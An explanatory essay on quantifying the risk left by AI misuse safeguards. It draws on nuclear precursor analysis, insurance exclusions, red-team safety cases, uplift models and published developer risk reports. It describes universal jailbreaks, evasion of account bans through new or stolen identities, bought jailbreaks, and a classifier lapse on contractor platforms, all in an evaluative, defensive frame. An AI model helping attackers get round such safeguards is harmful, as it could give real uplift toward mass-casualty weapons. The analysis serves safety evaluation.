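Some precursors are events in which the safety equipment has to operate. In July 2024, a reactor in Texas lost its outside power supply and shut down automatically, and its emergency generators started. The analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 4 in a million. Other precursors are hidden faults. At the Catawba plant, the analysts treated a failed part in the ventilation of an emergency generator's room as a fault lasting 274 days. The plant appeared to run normally because no emergency required the generator during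 that time.

The estimates depend heavily on a few serious events. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that from 1969 to 2005 analysts evaluated 63,005 events and conditions and found 262 precursors. Three had a conditional probability of an accident above 10%, so together they contribute at least 0.3 expected accidents. The other 259 together contribute between about 0.06 and 0.6. In the ten years to 2024, two of 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

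Hunter's report takes the lack of a rising trend over those ten years as a sign that oversight works. This is weak evidence, because two events dominate the total. Failures of emergency generators had also produced 16 precursors in three years, equalling the programme's record. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) explains that the programme mainly aims to assess all US plants together, not individual ones. Pooling dozens of reactors gives it enough events to analyse.

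### What would count as a precursor for an AI safeguard

An AI developer could define a precursor as any event in which part of the protection against an attack failed or a real attack nearly succeeded.

| Event | What failed | What could still have stopped an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier off on a contractor platform for eleven months | Blocking, logging and later review | The model's own refusals |
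| Outside researcher reports a universal jailbreak | Refusals and the classifier | Slower monitors and account bans |
| Monitor flags an attack that the classifier let through | Refusals and the classifier | Human review, if it came in time |
| Banned user returns through a reseller | The account ban | Refusals and the classifier |

For each event, the developer would estimate

expected successes = people with access × months of exposure × attacks per person per month × miss rate of the remaining safeguards

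Anthropic's lapse involved 50,000 people over eleven months. If the model's refusals would have missed half the attacks, the lapse scores 275,000 (50,000 people × 11 months × 0.5). A published jailbreak that works for three days on a service with 100 million users scores about 500,000 (100 million people × 0.1 months × 0.05) if slower monitors would still catch 95% of attackers in time. The jailbreak would be nearly twice as serious if people in both cases were equally likely to attack.

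The attack rate multiplies both scores, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it is needed to estimate the absolute risk. The jailbreak would lead to an expected 0.05 successes at one attack per 10 million person-months, and 0.0005 at one per billion. Precursor analysis can therefore show a developer which failures to fix first and whether partial failures are becoming more serious, but it leaves the attack rate unknown.

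The miss rate of the remaining safeguards also has to be estimated carefully. Engineers test emergency generators regularly and know roughly how often they fail to start. Planted attacks could similarly show how often a monitor or a review team misses an attack, but layers with shared blind spots fail together more often than their separate miss rates suggest. An attacker who learns of a gap will also use it while it lasts, whereas a generator doesn't fail because somebody has noticed that the outside power is off.

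Developers could pool their records of precursors, since each company will have only a few serious ones. The banks' experience suggests keeping a description of each event, including the attack route, the safeguard that failed and how long the fault lasted, so that other companies can judge whether it applies to them. Nuclear plants have to report precursors to a regulator, whereas a voluntary pool would tend to miss the most embarrassing cases. A company that monitored carefully would also look worse than one that did not monitor, because it would find more of them.

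### Insurance for AI in 2025 and 2026

Insurers' first widespread response to generative AI has been to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, quotes Verisk's aim of letting insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure". Their definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code. According to the law firm Fenwick, one of the exclusions removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, the kinds of harm a biological attack would cause.

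It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that filings were increasing but that the exclusions' use might not be known until policies came up for renewal. By November, Lucas (2026) described them in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* as spreading through general and professional liability policies. Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. The law firm Jones Day (2026) argues that existing policies may still pay for some AI losses, such as privacy claims or losses from a failed logistics system.

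Some insurers sell cover for AI. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. Insurers can price this risk because they can observe in ordinary use how often, for example, a customer-service chatbot gives wrong answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Such an audit can check that safeguards exist and withstand a set of tests, but it has the same limits as any other test when the attacks that matter are rare and adaptive.

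Insurers have little data on AI losses. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), says that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it, and that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If the 92% figure is right, insurers would learn little about AI risk from the security questions they already ask. But Kenneally's company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the claim. The figure also covers AI incidents in general, not attacks on safeguards.

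Even a well-informed price for a developer's liability policy would be a poor measure of the danger to the public, because the policy limit shields the insurer from the largest losses, which matter most to everyone else. Suppose an attack that would cost society $100 billion has an annual probability of 1 in 10,000. The expected cost to society is $10 million a year, but a policy that pays at most $500 million would have an expected payout of only $50,000 a year, and less if a court might not hold the developer liable.

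Insurers also depend on having many customers whose losses are largely independent. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than 20. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer could receive no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the remaining year.

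## From test results to an estimate of risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to estimate how much harm to expect. This depends on the safeguard's miss rate, but also on who attacks, how long they keep trying and what they could do with the help they get. For example, a 5% miss rate might be acceptable if one person a year makes a serious attempt, but too high if a thousand do.

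### Five steps and an open question

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends a five-step process for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep attackers out of the system, and some keep the others effective over time.
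3. Document the evidence that they are sufficient, such as red-teaming and automated attacks, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the original claim, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know whether a model is safe to release if finding a universal jailbreak takes 30 hours of work. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents one possible answer to that question, from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

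### From hours of effort to harm

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer worried about novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by a particular route.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents this route, and red teamers try to get as many answered as they can, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The result for each red teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

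The developer tests account bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts but learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, which sets the penalty. If a red teamer fulfils ten requests in 40 hours and triggers three bans, and a new account takes 15 hours, the developer records 85 hours on the curve.

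The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. Extending them is risky because a red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak can go from getting a few requests fulfilled to getting all of them fulfilled in a day, and a smooth line through the earlier points would not predict that jump. Partly for this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend testing continuously.

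An uplift model converts the curves into harm. Uplift is the extra risk that the assistant adds:

uplift = annual risk with the safeguarded assistant − annual risk with no assistant

annual risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The chance of success rises with the time a novice invests, so the average chance depends on how long novices persist. Experts estimate this persistence, along with the number of attempts, the harm, and the chance of success without an assistant. Tests of the unguarded model help them estimate how much it would speed up the work. Safeguards slow the novice down, so someone who spends one month working and three months evading safeguards has the same chance of success after four months as a user of the unguarded assistant has after one.

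As an invented example, suppose that safeguards always slow the work fourfold in this way and that novices give up after one, four or twelve months.

| Time before giving up | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 25% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5% | 2% | 10% | 4% |

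1,000 attempts would produce 1.5 successes with no assistant, 24.5 with an unguarded one and 4.5 with a safeguarded one. The safeguards cut the uplift from 23 successes to 3. But if 25% of novices persisted for a year and only 50% gave up after a month, the same safeguards would leave an uplift of 7. The red-team results would be identical in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from a judgement about how long novices persist.

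The model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. But an assistant that makes a weapon look feasible might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative.

### One month to respond

Safeguards can weaken after release as more people look for jailbreaks and share them. The imagined developer therefore keeps red-teaming during deployment and lets red teamers search forums and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could. If the risk model's forecast exceeds the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

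Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation in which novices start at random times and a universal jailbreak then suddenly makes the safeguards useless. After that, the novices progress as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. With the example inputs, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because a novice still needs a long time to finish the work.

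On those figures, a developer that needs a month to respond has two months to notice the problem. Anthropic took eleven months to discover that its classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't prompt more attempts. A one-month response would be too slow if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work.

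### What a developer can check without real attacks

The safety case depends on several claims, and a developer can test part of each one.

| Claim | What the developer can check | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The requests are representative | Whether separate groups of experts write similar lists | Whether real attackers would need something that no expert listed |
| Red teamers are more able than novices | Whether recruited novices do worse on the same harmless substitute requests | Whether a determined attacker resembles a recruit |
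| The test of bans is conservative | How long testers need to open a new account | How much faster illegal methods, such as using a stolen identity, would be |
| The test of patches is conservative | How long past fixes took | How many jailbreaks nobody reports |
| Safeguards stay in place | Whether planted tests get blocked on every known route | Whether there are routes that nobody has listed |

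The claim about ability concerns the average red teamer and the average novice. A novice can also buy a jailbreak from an expert, so the red team needs a budget for buying jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues also make the test easier than a real attack in some ways, for example by letting red teamers start with the easiest requests and telling them how each answer scored.

Patches are hard to test fairly because a red teamer with a new universal jailbreak could get the whole list of requests answered in an afternoon, while Clymer and colleagues assume a novice can use only about three answers a day. The developer in their example updates its safeguards every 24 hours in deployment, so during the test it updates them after every three fulfilled requests. The result is conservative only if real fixes are that fast. Anthropic admitted in its February 2026 risk report that fixing privately discovered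 jailbreaks took longer than it had hoped. If a fix took two weeks, a novice could get 42 useful answers at three a day, instead of just three.

Clymer and colleagues argue that the safeguards will stay in place because the developer has committed to keeping them and no outsider can remove them. Neither fact would have prevented Anthropic's lapse, because an internal software flag caused it. The February report describes regularly sending batches of identical test prompts through Anthropic's own service and two cloud platforms to check that the classifiers block the same content on each. Those tests didn't reveal that the classifiers were off on the contractor platforms, which shows how much this kind of testing depends on which routes it covers.

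Uplift studies can also partly measure the unguarded model's usefulness by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), developers' safety frameworks largely require such studies to use non-experts and to look for a material improvement in their ability to produce and deploy a weapon. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unguarded Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. But every participant made critical errors, and the scores rate only written plans, so experts still have to estimate the probability of building a weapon.

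Even if every claim held, the case would cover only novices using one route. Experts have to judge that no other route could push risk above the threshold. Anthropic's list of threats includes an attacker who steals the access key of a customer exempt from the classifiers, and a single life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. The institutional researchers in Anthropic's five biological cases were not novices. A developer would need to make a separate case for each kind of attacker and route, then add up the risks.

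Other companies' models complicate the comparison with "no assistant". The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, warns that attackers stopped by one model could look for another that helps them. A developer could argue that its model adds little risk because a competitor's is easier to jailbreak. Anthropic therefore assesses both the risk that its models add and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

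### Combining three uncertain numbers

A simpler calculation shows how much each input matters:

harmful events per year = serious attempts × miss rate under sustained effort × chance of harm after success

The miss rate in this estimate is the probability that someone who keeps trying gets enough help, so the success rate per prompt is the wrong input.

The following inputs are also invented.

| Input | Low | Central | High | High divided by low |
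|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 20 | 200 | 100 |
| Miss rate under sustained effort | 1% | 5% | 20% | 20 |
| Chance of harm after success | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 50 |
| Harmful events per year | 0.00002 | 0.01 | 2 | 100,000 |

The central estimate is one event per century, but the lowest and highest estimates are one event in 50,000 years and two a year. Uncertainty about the miss rate accounts for a factor of only 20 in that 100,000-fold range. Even if testing showed that the miss rate was exactly 5%, the lowest and highest estimates would still differ by a factor of 5,000.

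Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty because it assumes that all the inputs are at their worst, or all at their best, together. If each of the three inputs has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value and the inputs are independent, the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, combines the values, and repeats the process many times, as insurers do when they simulate years of losses.

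Suppose each range in the table is a 90% interval and the logarithm of each input follows a normal distribution. Then 90% of the results lie between about 0.0002 and 0.18 events per year, an 850-fold range. Knowing the miss rate exactly would reduce this to about 420-fold. The average result is about 0.05 events per year, five times the central estimate, because a few combinations of inputs produce very high results. A threshold for expected harm applies to this average, so a developer that multiplied its three central estimates would understate the risk.

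The inputs may not be independent, though. A published jailbreak would raise the miss rate and might also encourage more attempts, and that correlation would widen the range again. If all three inputs always rose and fell together, multiplying the extremes would be correct.

In its August 2026 risk report, as described by thezvi, Anthropic estimated the risk from novel weapons. It put the chance that a given well-resourced actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Its overall estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range that exactly matches the result of multiplying the extremes (10 × 10 × 4). If the three inputs were independent 90% intervals like those in the earlier example, the range would be about 34-fold, or roughly 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170.

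That narrower range would be more accurate only if the inputs were sound. thezvi considers the estimated chance of use far too low, especially for accidental releases, and thinks a large state that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try. A simulation can't correct errors in its inputs, because it only combines the ranges that experts give it.

### How developers report safeguard effectiveness

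For known types of biological and chemical weapon, Anthropic states its overall conclusion in words, such as the February rating that it later revised. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, notes that Anthropic set out its model of misalignment risk more formally than its model of biological and chemical risk.

The February report gives one number about the safeguards, Anthropic's earlier prediction that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February, Anthropic knew of none that had been public since the classifiers launched. It had also found none in private spaces, but said this might only be because it lacked access to the right ones.

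If jailbreaks work on one day in ten, the safeguards provide less than 90% protection, because an attacker can wait for those days. Over three months, the attacker would have nine such days and, at three useful answers a day, would get 27 answers. At one day in five, they would get 54. Anthropic thinks a novice would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so jailbreak availability at the upper end of its prediction might slow such an attacker down without stopping the project. Bans and the poorer answers that jailbreaks often produce would reduce the total.

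Anthropic has also given less priority to the slower monitors meant to help estimate how often jailbreaks occur in real traffic. It said in February that it had not found their results "actionable enough to prioritize". It therefore relies mainly on bounty programmes, outside red teams and searches for published jailbreaks to judge the classifiers.

Outside reviewers have criticised the evidence behind some of Anthropic's verdicts. The research organisation METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for that risk, which is separate from misuse. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the company's conclusion about a later model's ability to help design novel weapons may have relied on fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing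 chemical weapons.

### Explicit numbers and false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that a forecast in words, such as "significantly" higher risk, is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts that annual damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, the modellers know they have something to correct. Numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree, which is one reason *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives for publishing its estimates. For example, thezvi could dispute the chance of use separately from the chance of an attempt because Anthropic had published both.

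Estimating risk in numbers can also reveal that a safeguard that sounds effective leaves a large risk. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI systems that enable an additional 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and help them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Safeguards that removed 95% of that increase would still leave about 600 of those expected deaths a year.

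The main objection is that biology lacks the data such models need. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the resulting harm for each of several kinds of attack, then add up the results. For cyberattacks, they could start from estimates of total damage, although many of their other inputs are illustrative. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold and used the model only to identify what evidence was missing.

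The absence of a catastrophe provides some information, because an event on that scale would be hard to miss even if nobody traced it to an AI system. But two years without one would show only that the rate is below about 1.5 a year, at 95% confidence, which barely lowers the top of the range in the example.

A developer that wants to release a model can also choose inputs that keep the estimate under its threshold, and outsiders would struggle to prove those inputs wrong. Banks' capital models had this weakness, since very different results fitted the same loss records. Choosing the most cautious value for every input isn't a solution either, because in the example it gives two events a year, 200 times the central estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations can "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

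It is also hard to be confident in the argument as a whole. The example safety case has eleven claims at its lowest level. If each had a 95% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be only 57%. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.5% confidence in each claim, which few of the judgements in the case could justify. The 57% is not the probability that the system is safe enough, because the claims are probably not independent and a false claim doesn't necessarily push risk above the threshold.

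These objections are good reasons not to treat 0.01 events a year as a measurement, and not to approve a release because an estimate falls just below a threshold. They aren't reasons to use a verbal rating instead, since it depends on the same uncertain judgements without showing them. The numbers are more reliable for comparing options, because halving the miss rate halves the expected harm however many attempts there are, as long as attackers don't change their behaviour.

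If developers published their inputs, outsiders could also update an estimate when something goes wrong. Suppose a developer had published the central estimates in the example and then found that 2% of serious attempts would have come through a platform with no working safeguards. The overall miss rate would be 6.9% instead of 5%, and the expected number of harmful events would be 38% higher. When Anthropic changed its rating from very low to low, readers could not tell whether the estimated risk had risen by 38% or tenfold.
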